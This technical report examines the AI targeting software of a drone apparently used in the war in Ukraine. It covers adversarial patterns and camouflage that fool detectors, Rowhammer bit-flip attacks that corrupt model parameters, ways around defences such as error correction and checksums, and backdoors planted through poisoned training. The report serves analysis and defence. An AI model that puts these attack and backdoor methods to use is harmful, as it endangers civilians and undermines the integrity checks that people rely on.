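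Better recognition makes a weapon of this kind more dangerous to civilians. If the software detects 60 of every 100 propane tanks that come into view, the other 40 survive because it missed them. If the designers improve it to detect 95, only five survive. The measures used to judge a detector would all improve, because they cover only whether its labels match each object's true class, not whether that class should have been on the target list.

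Some petrol stations supply army vehicles, and one that does may be a military objective. But the shape of a tank on camera doesn't show whether the station supplies the army, just as the shape of a van doesn't show what it is carrying. By listing propane tanks as a target, the designers treated every station the drone might reach the same way, whether or not it supplied the army. At Minab, by contrast, the false classification applied to one site, and someone who checked that site could have corrected it.

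The more immediate cause of the deaths on 6 July was that the drone hit a building on the way, which was a failure of navigation or flight control. Even a perfectly accurate propane tank detector would not have prevented this, because it does not need to recognise walls.

Nobody has published the drone's video or a log of its detections, so it may still have been heading for something it mistook for a propane tank. Kushnikov's remark about virtual reality suggests that at least some of the training images were computer-generated. In the radar experiment with MSTAR vehicles, training on simulated images made networks less accurate on real ones. A propane tank should be easy to simulate because it is a plain cylinder, but water tanks and the backs of some lorries are cylinders too.

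### What a captor can learn from the module

The terrain images are useful mainly for air defence. They show the ground the drone was meant to cross, so they can indicate its route and perhaps where it came from. If the Russians loaded the same images onto every drone, the images might also show routes to places they had not yet attacked. Some may contain landmarks that defenders could obscure, although a river bend or a road junction is much harder to hide than a tank.

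A class list shows which objects the software can recognise, but not necessarily which it will attack. A detector may need to recognise rivers for navigation and people for some other reason. The rest of the code is at least as informative because it can contain the confidence threshold, the order in which the drone prefers its targets and what it does if it finds none. *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii*, an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, says the drone decided according to priorities loaded in advance. Kramer mentions only the types of target, so the claim about priorities needs better support.

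The list is also useful as evidence of intent. Code that lists propane tanks as targets would make it harder to believe an attacker who claimed, after a strike on a petrol station, that the drone was aiming at an army lorry nearby. Investigators would have to show that the code came from the drone in question and that nobody had altered it since.

The accounts mention terrain images, code, navigation algorithms and a set of recognisable objects, but not parameters. The module very likely held some, because a detector can't run without them and this one had to work without a radio link. A damaged storage chip could have lost them while keeping other files. Investigators may also have the parameters but prefer not to say so, because an announcement would prompt the Russians to change them.

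Even an intact file might be awkward to use, because engineers often convert a trained network into a compiled form that runs quickly on one kind of chip. The file still contains the parameters, but the captor has to reconstruct the network around them before analyzing it mathematically. Without doing so, the captor can still run the model, if the rest of the software works, and see what it outputs for any picture.

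Ukrainian engineers could help protect civilians just by running the model on photographs of local buses, ambulances and water tanks and recording which ones it labels as targets. This would measure a real weapon's false-positive rate for the vehicles it would encounter in that city. No public test has measured this, and there is no report that anyone has tried it with the Molniya's software.

### Why it helps to have the parameters

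An attacker with white-box access can hold the parameters fixed and calculate the slope of the loss for each number in the image, just as engineers do for each parameter during training. These slopes together are the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the slopes are g₁ to g_n, and an attacker changes the numbers by small amounts d₁ to d_n, then approximately

$$\text{change in loss} = g_1 d_1 + g_2 d_2 + \dots + g_n d_n$$

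If no number may change by more than a small amount ε, the sum is largest when each one changes by ε in the direction of its slope. The loss then rises by ε times the total size of the slopes, which can be large even if each slope is tiny, because there are so many of them.

In the first section's example, "military truck" led "civilian truck" by one point of raw score. The formula for the loss also applies to this lead. The image had 640 × 640 × 3 numbers, or about 1.23 million. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness level, out of 256, changes the lead by a millionth of a point. Changing them all by one level in the direction that reduces the lead would lower it by about 1.23 points and change the label to "civilian truck", without any difference a person could see in the picture.

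If someone instead changes every number by one level up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out. The typical result is about 1,100 (the square root of 1.23 million) times a millionth of a point, or roughly 0.001 points, which is far too little to affect the label. In this example, knowing the right directions makes a change of the same size about 1,100 times as effective. In real networks, the slopes differ in size and shift as the image changes, but knowing the directions still gives the same kind of advantage.

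An attacker who can only send the model images could estimate the slopes by changing one number in the image at a time, which would take more than a million queries for a single picture. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that need fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacker still needs a working copy of the model to query. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate all the slopes with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

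Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy demonstrated the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). Their classifier recognised a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too faint to see, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. This depended on editing the image file directly. Someone who wants to deceive a drone has to change the object in front of the camera, and a change of one brightness level would be lost in the paint, the haze or the camera's noise.

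### From a toy turtle to cars seen from above

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues showed that a physical object could fool a classifier from many angles. They had full access to a standard classifier with 1,000 labels, and they designed a surface pattern to make it label a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Earlier patterns tended to fail when the camera moved, so the team chose one that worked on average across many simulated views, with different distances, angles, lighting and backgrounds.

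In 100 photographs of the printed turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in two and something else in 16. A baseball with a pattern meant to make it look like an espresso was less effective. The classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in ten. The turtle is an early, deliberate example of the error this report covers, in which a model labels a harmless object as a weapon. However, the turtle was small and photographed at close range, and the classifier never had to find it in a landscape.

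Detectors are harder to fool, especially when the camera is moving. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that altered stop signs deceived a detector only at some distances and angles, so an approaching car would recognise the sign in most frames. Their title overstated the result, because the patterns they tested were not designed to work across many views.

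In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used the parameters of a detector called YOLOv2 to design a poster that covered a stop sign. The poster made YOLOv2 miss the sign in over 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, a detector that they had not used to design the poster, missed the sign in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors.

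The outdoor figures are a rough measure of what an attacker gains from having the right parameters. The pattern worked nearly twice as often on the model it was made for as on a different one. But two detectors and one poster are too few to generalise from, and Faster R-CNN may have been harder to fool.

Even 72.5% may not be enough against a weapon. At 24 frames a second, which a detector for drone images has reached on a Jetson Orin Nano, the model would still detect the object in about six or seven frames every second. The pattern offers little protection if the software attacks after one confident detection, but it could work well if the software requires detections in ten frames in a row. The code sets how many detections trigger an attack, so a captor who can read the code as well as the parameters can better judge how effective a pattern needs to be.

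In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patterns on or near real cars. The patterns made the detector significantly worse at finding the cars in overhead images. They identified changes in light, weather, season and the distance between the camera and the car as obstacles to the attack.

A pattern works only if the camera is close enough to resolve it. At 25 centimetres per pixel, as in the small truck pictures of the Australian test, any finer detail blurs into a single colour. A pattern with larger patches can work from further away but gives the designer fewer patches to adjust. The fine detail becomes visible as a drone dives, but perhaps only after the software has chosen its target.

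These experiments are four to nine years old, and their success rates are not estimates for the Molniya or any other current weapon. Newer detectors may resist the old patterns, but attackers can design new ones. The tests of cars and signs also aimed to hide objects from the detector. Making a bus look like a missile launcher from every angle a drone might see it from is usually harder, because the detector has to give one particular wrong label instead of just failing to give the right one.

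### Plastic sheets and striped trucks

Rzeczpospolita reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to make the tanks harder for software to recognise. Spider's Web also mentions the covers, and reports that anti-drone nets now hang over more than 385 kilometres of road. The nets can stop a drone whether a person or a program is steering it.

The sheets are only loosely adversarial examples, since nobody is known to have calculated their position from a model's parameters. They hide part of the cylinder and break up its outline, and a network trained on simulated tanks was probably never shown one half covered in plastic. Placing the sheets requires knowing what the drone is looking for, which investigators say they learned from the code, but it doesn't require the parameters.

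Neither article says whether the sheets have worked. A drone that misses a covered tank might crash, fly on or attack the next object on its list, which could be worse if that object is a fuel pump with a queue of cars. With a working copy of the software, engineers could photograph the sheets from the air and see which arrangement lowers the model's confidence most. Otherwise, they would have to wait for attacks and try to work out why a drone missed.

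The Russian army has tried to deceive Ukrainian drones in a similar way. *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 article by Chapple for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes military vehicles painted in patterns like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. The patterns could hide the vehicles from drones, but AI experts told the broadcaster that any vivid pattern is useful only for a short time.

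One likely reason is that the other side can photograph the trucks, label the pictures and retrain its model. The stripes may then become the easiest way to recognise an army truck. This could endanger a civilian lorry with bold stripes, for the same reason that a fire engine may have been in danger in the Australian test, where the training pictures included bright red gunfire. Camouflage meant to protect soldiers could therefore raise the false-positive rate for civilians.

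### Keeping a captured model unreadable

The standard protection for stored parameters is encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. A common 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a captor can't try them all. Nvidia's software for the Jetson Orin supports disk encryption, and the Russian engineers could presumably have used it. Perhaps encryption was too much trouble for a test, or they expected the explosion to destroy the computer.

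The key is hard to store safely because a drone, unlike a laptop, has to start its software without someone typing in a password. If the key is in an ordinary file beside the parameters, the captor finds both. Designers can put it in a protected part of the chip that releases it only to approved software. The key is then much harder to read, and the captor may need laboratory equipment to do it. The launch crew can also load the key into temporary memory just before take-off, so that it disappears when the power fails.

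Data in a drone's memory may not disappear as soon as the power is cut. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that common memory chips of the time kept their contents for seconds after losing power, and for much longer when cooled. A more practical risk is that a drone lands intact with its battery still connected. The detector needs its parameters in readable form to run, so a captor who reaches the drone while it is still on may be able to copy them from memory.

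A drone can also erase its data when it crashes. If the model is encrypted, deleting its 16- or 32-byte key makes the file useless and takes a fraction of a second. The deletion needs a trigger, such as a shock sensor or a switch that detects an opened case. An overly sensitive sensor would disable drones during rough handling before launch, while a slow one could lose power before it reacts, perhaps because of the same fault that stopped the warhead from exploding.

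Human crews also have trouble destroying sensitive material before it is captured. In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The crew had time to smash equipment and throw documents out of the aircraft, but investigators later found that classified material had been left for the Chinese to examine.

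Using many drones makes the parameters harder to keep secret, because every drone of a type may carry the same file. Suppose that each drone has a 2% chance of coming down with its parameters readable. The chance that the enemy gets at least one copy from 100 drones is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If encryption and erasure reduce the 2% to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10% for 100 drones but rises to 63% for 1,000. Reaching 1,000 drones would take about a month at the dozens a day that Beskrestnov describes.

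Designers can limit the damage by retraining the model regularly, so that a stolen copy goes out of date. Patterns made for the old version might still sometimes work on the new one, as the stop-sign poster did on a second detector. The class list would stay useful to defenders for longer than the parameters. The Russians can change the parameters in a software update, but if they still want to hit propane tanks, defenders still know what to cover.

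Reading a captured module also doesn't give the enemy control over drones that are still flying. To make those drones mislabel objects by altering their parameters, an attacker would need access to the files before launch or to the computer's memory during flight.

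## Bit flips that make a classifier fail

A computer stores a neural network's parameters in memory as binary digits, and changing a single digit from 0 to 1 can make a classifier useless. Researchers showed this in simulations in 2019, on a graphics card in 2025 and on a desktop computer in 2026. They attacked classifiers of everyday photographs rather than military models, and in the 2025 and 2026 attacks the attacker could already run a program on the same machine as the model. Storing parameters in 8 bits limits the damage from a typical flip, but 8-bit models keep a few numbers at higher precision, and those remain vulnerable.

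### What one digit is worth

A 32-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2, and the eight digits that set its scale are called the exponent. The stored exponent is 127 higher than the true one, which avoids the need for negative exponents. The number 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight digits gives 11111110, or 254, and the true exponent becomes 127:

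$$0.5 = 1 \times 2^{-1} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 \times 2^{127} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{38}$$

Flipping the sign digit of 0.5 would give −0.5, and flipping the last significant digit would change the number by about 0.00000006. Almost all parameters in a trained network are between −2 and 2, so their top exponent digit is 0 and can only flip to 1, which makes the number much larger. A flip from 1 to 0 elsewhere in the exponent moves the number closer to zero. In the 16-bit format, which has a shorter exponent, flipping the top exponent digit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

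In an 8-bit signed integer, the top digit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping its top digit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1, or −123. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a parameter that the same flip changes from 85 to −43.

Flipping one bit changes an 8-bit number by at most 128 steps, and the scale factor determines the size of each step. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) set the factor so that the largest parameter in a layer becomes 127. The largest possible change from one flip is therefore about the size of the layer's largest parameter. With a factor of 0.01, the flip from 5 to −123 changes the parameter from 0.05 to −1.23.

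### From one wrong number to a wrong label

Suppose a bit flip in the truck example changes one of a filter's parameters from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸. The filter multiplies this parameter by the brightness of a pixel, say 0.6, and gets about 10³⁸. It then adds 26 other products, but none is much larger than 1, so they don't change the total. The filter therefore outputs an enormous number almost everywhere in the image.

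If the next layer is the last, it multiplies this feature by one parameter for each class and adds the result to that class's score. With invented parameters, the scores change like this:

| Label | Score before | Parameter for the damaged feature | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 3 | 0.1 | 10³⁷ |
| Civilian truck | 2 | −0.2 | −2 × 10³⁷ |
| Bus | −1 | 0.3 | 3 × 10³⁷ |

Softmax gives "bus" a share of 1.00. A picture of a tank or an empty road would get the same label, because the original scores are negligible next to numbers this large. In a deeper network, the error spreads to every feature in the next layer. Some sums may exceed 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number the format can hold, and the output may then be infinity or a code for "not a number".

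Many networks replace negative sums with zero between layers, which stops a huge negative number from passing to the next layer. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues tested how much this helps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. About 50% of the parameters were vulnerable. The share rose to 99% when they trained the network with a function that lets negative sums through.

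Flipping one bit of an 8-bit parameter usually has a much smaller effect. Suppose the parameter that goes from 0.05 to −1.23 is in the last layer and links a feature with a value of 1 to "military truck". That label's score falls from 3 to 1.72, below the score of 2 for "civilian truck", so the label changes to "civilian truck". A missile launcher whose label leads the next one by four points, as in the earlier example, would keep its label.

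Several bit flips in 8-bit weights can together greatly reduce a network's accuracy, especially when they are in early layers. When Rakin and colleagues restricted their attack to the first layer of the VGG16 network, 20 flips cut its accuracy to about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The same number of flips in the last layer left the accuracy at about 85%. Later layers multiply and combine an error from an early layer, whereas an error in the last layer affects the class scores directly.

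For a targeting system, the danger to civilians depends on which label the damaged model gives. In the district with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, a model that labelled everything "military" would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, while one that labelled everything "civilian" would find no targets. An operator would probably notice either failure within minutes, but a weapon that selects its own targets has no operator watching the labels. The attacks in this section are meant only to destroy accuracy, so the attacker doesn't choose the label. Causing a specific error takes a different kind of attack.

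### Simulated flips in 2019

Hong and colleagues examined 19 classifiers with 32-bit parameters, ranging from small networks that read digits to large ones that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In the digit networks, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. A full test of the largest network, a version of VGG16 with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so for the networks with 1,000 classes they flipped only the highest bit of the exponent in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

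In nearly all the networks, between 40% and 50% of the parameters were vulnerable. Every network had at least one parameter where a single bit flip removed more than 90% of the network's accuracy. In the five networks where the team compared flip directions, all the damaging flips went from 0 to 1, as expected from the arithmetic.

The team considered Rowhammer to judge whether an attacker could cause such flips. A memory chip stores each binary digit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it many times a second. If a program accesses one row very frequently, the charge in nearby rows leaks faster, and a weak cell may change its value before the next refresh. The program can therefore alter another program's data without permission to write to it. However, the attacker can't flip just any digit, because the weak cells are in fixed places that differ from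 chip to chip.

Hong and colleagues simulated the Rowhammer attacks in this work, using a database of flips that other researchers had measured on 12 sets of memory chips. They assumed a cloud server on which the attacker and the victim each run their own programs. An attacker who knew the parameters and could place them on weak cells succeeded every time. The team also simulated a "blind" attacker who knew nothing about the model and couldn't control where the flips landed, and allowed this attacker up to 300 attempts per run.

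The blind attacker damaged VGG16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs. The count ranged from 24 on the most vulnerable chips to one on the chips with the fewest usable flips, and in that one run a single flip removed 99.9% of the model's accuracy. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program, so the damaged model usually kept producing labels.

Rakin and colleagues attacked 8-bit networks, which are harder to damage. They used the same calculus as training to estimate how much flipping each stored digit would raise the loss, and then flipped the most damaging ones. These were the results on the photographs with 1,000 classes, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time:

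| 8-bit network | Accuracy before | Flips needed to push it below 0.2% | Bits in the stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.1% | 17 | 489 million |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 13 | 94 million |
| ResNet-34 | 73.1% | 11 | 174 million |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 11 | 204 million |

Flipping 100 random bits of ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the attack depends on knowing which 13 bits to flip. To find them, the attacker needed every parameter and a sample of 256 images, but not the training data. All these flips were also simulated, and the attacker could choose any bit. On a real chip, a chosen bit may not be in a memory cell weak enough to flip.

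*DeepHammer* (2020) presents a search that accounts for this limit. It uses a map of the weak cells in the target machine's memory to look for damaging bits that the attacker can flip there.

### A graphics card in 2025

Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own type of memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU, the Nvidia A6000, a model found in workstations and cloud services. They found only eight bits that would flip in the four sections of memory they tested.

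The team used four of these flips on five well-known photograph classifiers with 16-bit parameters. Two flips changed the top exponent digit of whichever parameter was in that place. One of these cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the average for the five networks from 71.26% to 0.08%. The other two flips changed significant digits and made almost no difference to accuracy.

These are the worst results out of 50 attempts for each network, and each set of 50 took about half an hour. Each attempt flipped a bit in a different, randomly chosen parameter, so the attacker didn't need to know the parameters. Eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the accuracy on average. The team found no flip that hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit parameter, but thought a longer search would probably find one.

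The attack worked only if the victim's model and the attacker's program took turns running on the same card, the memory-management software let the attacker influence where the model's parameters were stored, and error correction was off. The team saw no flips on two other Nvidia cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080. They couldn't determine why, but the A100 corrects single flips by default, which could have hidden any that occurred.

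Later work suggests that other cards have the same problem. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 cards with the A6000's type of memory, GDDR6, and found most of them vulnerable. They couldn't produce the fault on cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7.

### 8-bit networks without knowing the parameters

8-bit storage does not fully protect parameters against an attacker who can't read them, as Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) show in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. The 2019 results had suggested that it was a good defence, because Hong and colleagues found that converting one digit classifier to 8 bits reduced its share of vulnerable parameters from 49% to zero.

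An "8-bit" network stores its filters in 8 bits, but many systems keep its biases, the constants it adds to each sum, as 32-bit integers. There are few biases, so the extra precision takes up little space. Flipping a high bit of a 32-bit integer can change it by up to about two billion. The network adds each bias to a feature at every position in the image, so one corrupted bias can push that feature to its upper or lower limit in every image.

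Abumandour and colleagues compared random flips in high-precision and 8-bit parameters. In ResNet18, a flip in a high-precision parameter typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in an 8-bit parameter typically had no effect on accuracy. In the six networks they tested, between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits were in the 8-bit part. Random flips therefore nearly always hit 8-bit parameters and do little harm, which explains why 8-bit models had seemed so robust. The digit reader of 2019 may have lacked this difference between parameters because Hong and colleagues converted those in all its layers to 8 bits.

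An attacker can target the biases without reading any parameters, since their size and type follow from the network's structure, and almost any bit in them will do. When the team simulated flips that landed wherever the attacker wanted within the biases, at least 89.8% of runs on each of the six networks reached chance accuracy within 32 flips. The team then carried out the attack on a desktop computer with an Intel processor, up-to-date software and memory that has a built-in protection against Rowhammer:

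| Network and task | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Chance accuracy | Average number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, ten kinds of object | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18, ten kinds of object | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50, ten kinds of object | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1, whether a photo shows a person | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN, spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |

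The attacker in this test had an ordinary user account on the same computer and no access to the model file, but knew the network's structure. The structure is easier to learn than the parameters, because many systems use public designs such as the YOLO family. The attacker also had to run the program at the right moments while the model was loading. Fewer than 3% of the attacks on these image and speech networks crashed the program.

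Retraining the model can make a stolen copy out of date, but it gives little protection against bit flips. In a simulation, the team kept training the six networks while flipping up to four bits in each of 50 rounds. Four networks fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet18 and ResNet50 recovered some accuracy between flips, but still ended at 16.4% and 24.6% on average.

### Faults without an attacker

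Memory errors also occur by accident, for example when a particle produced by cosmic rays hits a chip. The network computes with whatever number is stored, so an accidental flip in the top exponent digit does the same damage as a deliberate one.

Hong and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of a parameter in VGG16 cut accuracy by more than a tenth for 42.1% of the parameters. That bit is one of 32 in each parameter, so a random flip has roughly a 1.3% chance of doing this much damage. The chance is usually much lower in an 8-bit network. Abumandour and colleagues tested six networks and saw almost no change in median accuracy on five of them after 64 random flips. The sixth, a speech network, keeps nearly a tenth of its parameter bits in 32-bit integers, and its accuracy fell to chance in a third of the runs.

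A bit flip in memory normally disappears when the software reloads the model from an intact file. An investigator who examined that file after a wrongful strike would find nothing wrong, whether the flip was an accident or an attack. A record of memory errors, or of the parameters in use during the strike, would be better evidence.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory deals with accidents and attacks by storing extra bits computed from the data. According to *GPUThor* (2026), cards like the A6000 appear to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, or 6.25% more memory. This code can repair any single flipped bit in the 16 bytes, and can detect but not repair any two.

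The code treats only some patterns of digits as valid, and any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. After one flip, the original is the only valid pattern one digit away, so the memory restores it. After two flips, several valid patterns may be equally close, so the memory can only report an error. After three flips, the data may be one digit away from a different valid pattern, in which case the memory changes the data to that pattern and reports a successful correction.

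Lin and colleagues found that error correction slowed machine-learning programs on their A6000 by 3% to 10%, which they considered reasonable. Error correction would have stopped their attack, since they found only single flips, which it can correct. In July 2025, after they announced the attack, Nvidia urged its customers to turn error correction on (The Hacker News, 2025).

That advice worked for about a year. In August 2026, Nvidia issued a security notice about GPUThor, a stronger attack from the University of Toronto, where the GPUHammer team also works. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* calls it the first Rowhammer attack to defeat error correction on Nvidia's cards. GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of card with error correction off, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack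 has been detected*. At that rate, two or three flips will sometimes fall in the same 16 bytes.

CyberInsider reports that with error correction on, the researchers saw 387 double errors that the memory detected but couldn't repair, and two triple errors that it repaired wrongly. Only the wrong repairs, about 0.5% of these errors, were silent, and a silent error would still have to hit an important digit to ruin a classifier. The detected errors forced the card to reset about once every two hours, which stops every program running on it. In a targeting system, error correction would mostly replace wrong labels with outages, which are safer for civilians and much easier to notice.

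The researchers also used the flips to take full control of the computer while error correction was on. This is more serious than damaging a classifier, because someone with full control could overwrite the parameters. Error correction still helps against accidental flips and weaker attacks, but it isn't enough if strangers can run programs on the same card. Some Nvidia cards can give each user a separate part of the memory, or give one user the whole card. Lin and colleagues expect either arrangement to block their attack, because it needs the attacker's and the victim's data in the same section of memory.

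### Limits, checksums and hashes

Other defences change the model itself. The simplest way to limit the enormous numbers a bit flip can produce in a floating-point network is to cap every feature at the highest value it reaches on normal images. In Hong and colleagues' test on AlexNet, this reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 47.3% to 5.3% without lowering accuracy. A fixed cap of 6 reduced the share to 2.8% but lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%.

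Capping a network's features did little against the attack on biases. Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, a defence that uses such caps, and it left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six networks. An 8-bit network already limits its features to nearly the same range as Ranger does, and a feature stuck at its limit is enough to ruin the result. Stricter caps reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but on the other five networks the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs.

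A checksum is a short number that the software calculates from a block of parameters before use and recalculates while the model is running. The simplest checksum is the sum of the parameters. For example, the parameters 5, 12 and −7 add up to 10. If the top bit of the 5 flips, the 5 becomes −123 and the sum becomes −118, so the mismatch reveals the error. But if the top bit of the −7 also flips, the −7 becomes 121, the sum is 10 again and the check misses both errors.

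A hash mixes the numbers in a more complicated way, so such cancellations are very unlikely. RADAR, a defence against the kind of attack that Rakin and colleagues devised, uses a 2-bit checksum for each group of parameters. HASHTAG calculates hashes for the layers that such an attack would probably choose. Both save time by concentrating on the parameters or digits that an attacker who can read the model would pick. Abumandour and colleagues argue that their attack avoids these checks because it targets the biases instead. This is plausible, but they didn't test the attack against either defence.

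An obvious remedy would be to include the biases in the checks, which would take little extra computation because there are so few of them. Checking every parameter would also catch accidental faults, but the check has to be repeated for as long as the model runs. At an assumed hashing speed of one gigabyte a second, a small computer would take about 72 milliseconds to check the largest YOLO27 model, which is 72 megabytes in 8-bit form. That is longer than the roughly 41 milliseconds the drone detector on the Jetson needed per frame. Checking once a minute would use almost none of the computer's time, but the model could then give wrong labels for up to a minute.

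### Decoys, a second model and obfuscation

NeuroPots adds decoy parameters to the network. They look like the most damaging ones to flip, so an attacker who searches the model for weak points should choose them. The software checks the decoys and, if one has changed, restores the parameters from a protected copy. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports that NeuroPots increases running time by 9.7% and lowers accuracy by 1.4%. Decoys attract only attackers who search for weak points, so they would not reliably detect a random fault. Abumandour and colleagues argue that they also wouldn't stop an attack that doesn't read the parameters.

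DeepDyve runs a small second model alongside the main one and repeats the calculation when the two disagree. Yan and colleagues report that this adds 9.1% more computation. Repeating the calculation can correct a momentary error, but not one caused by a flipped parameter, because the parameter stays flipped. Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve with a second model half the size of the main one and attacked both, with 20 flips in each. The defence then flagged more than 96% of inputs, compared with 9% in normal use, but it couldn't recover the right answers. It still worked as an alarm, which could be enough if the system stops proposing targets when the alarm goes off.

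Yan and colleagues' own defence, ObfusBFA, inserts random dummy operations into the program to move the important bits to unpredictable places. An attacker who aims at chosen bits should then flip random ones instead. The team reports that this added little delay and preserved accuracy against six earlier attacks, even when the attacker knew about the defence and could flip more bits.

ObfusBFA relies on random bit flips being nearly harmless. That is true for most of an 8-bit network but not for its biases, so Abumandour and colleagues expect their attack to get past the defence, though they haven't tested this. The attacker also needs to predict roughly where the program will store the biases, and dummy operations might make that harder.

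## Hidden triggers planted in a model's parameters

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that causes a chosen error only when a chosen trigger, such as a painted pattern, appears in the picture. The model labels all other pictures normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the change. Researchers have planted backdoors in object detectors by controlling their training, and in image classifiers by flipping a single bit in a running computer's memory. A 2022 proof shows that no practical inspection could find certain backdoors, although the strongest version of the proof covers only very simple networks. Signing model files, scanning models, retraining them and using a second model each stop some backdoors but miss others.

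### Normal accuracy and one chosen error

The bit flips described in the previous section push a feature to an extreme value in every picture, which corrupts every label. A backdoor relies on a feature that stays near zero in ordinary pictures and becomes large only when the trigger is present. The attacker raises the parameter that links this feature to the chosen label.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a tank a raw score of 6 for "tank" and 1 for "civilian truck". One minor feature has a value of 0.1 in ordinary pictures and 10 in pictures with the trigger. The attacker raises its parameter for "civilian truck" from 0.094 to 1.5. The score for "tank" stays at 6, and the score for "civilian truck" changes like this:

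| Picture | Value of the feature | Score with the original parameter | Score with the altered parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank without the trigger | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Tank with the trigger | 10 | 1.9 | 16.0 |

The altered model still labels an ordinary tank correctly, but it labels a tank carrying the trigger as a "civilian truck". Both the trigger and the altered parameter are needed for this error. An attacker could also choose "tank" as the label, and the system would then label a civilian truck carrying the trigger as a tank.

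Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures without the trigger that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen label. A backdoor needs both to be high. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model that gives every picture the attacker's label has a perfect success rate but no working backdoor.

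Take a buyer who tests a model on 1,000 clean vehicle images before accepting it. These invented results compare an honest model with a backdoored copy:

| Test | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean images: labelled correctly | 950 | 949 |
| 200 tanks with the trigger: labelled "civilian truck" | 4 | 198 |

The buyer sees only the first row, because running the second test requires knowing the trigger. The score of a model that is right 95% of the time would typically vary by about seven images from one set of 1,000 to the next, so chance could easily explain a difference of one image.

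A larger clean test is unlikely to help. If one ordinary picture in 10,000 contained something like the trigger, a test of 1,000 pictures would include one about 10% of the time. That picture would add one error to the 50 the buyer already expects.

### Backdoors planted in training

The first work on backdoors, BadNets, dates from 2017. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes the BadNets method, in which an attacker stamps a small coloured patch on some of the training pictures and gives those pictures a label the attacker has chosen. The model learns its normal task from the clean pictures, and learns from the altered ones to give the attacker's label whenever the patch appears, whatever else is in the picture.

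This works well on classifiers, but a detector can draw several boxes round one object. Dunnett and colleagues found that an earlier attack called BadDet nearly always produced the chosen label, while the detector often gave the same object its true label as well. An operator who saw "tank" and "civilian truck" on the same vehicle would have a reason to look again. Their own method, BadDet+, adds a penalty during training whenever the detector gives an object with the trigger its true label. They tested it on three detectors trained on MS COCO, the collection of everyday photographs:

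| Detector | Average precision without a backdoor | Average precision with BadDet+ | Chosen label given, BadDet+ | True label also given, BadDet | True label also given, BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2% | 38.2% | 99.3% | 75.9% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0% | 36.2% | 99.5% | 44.7% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 50.4% | 44.7% | 97.3% | 58.3% | 1.5% |

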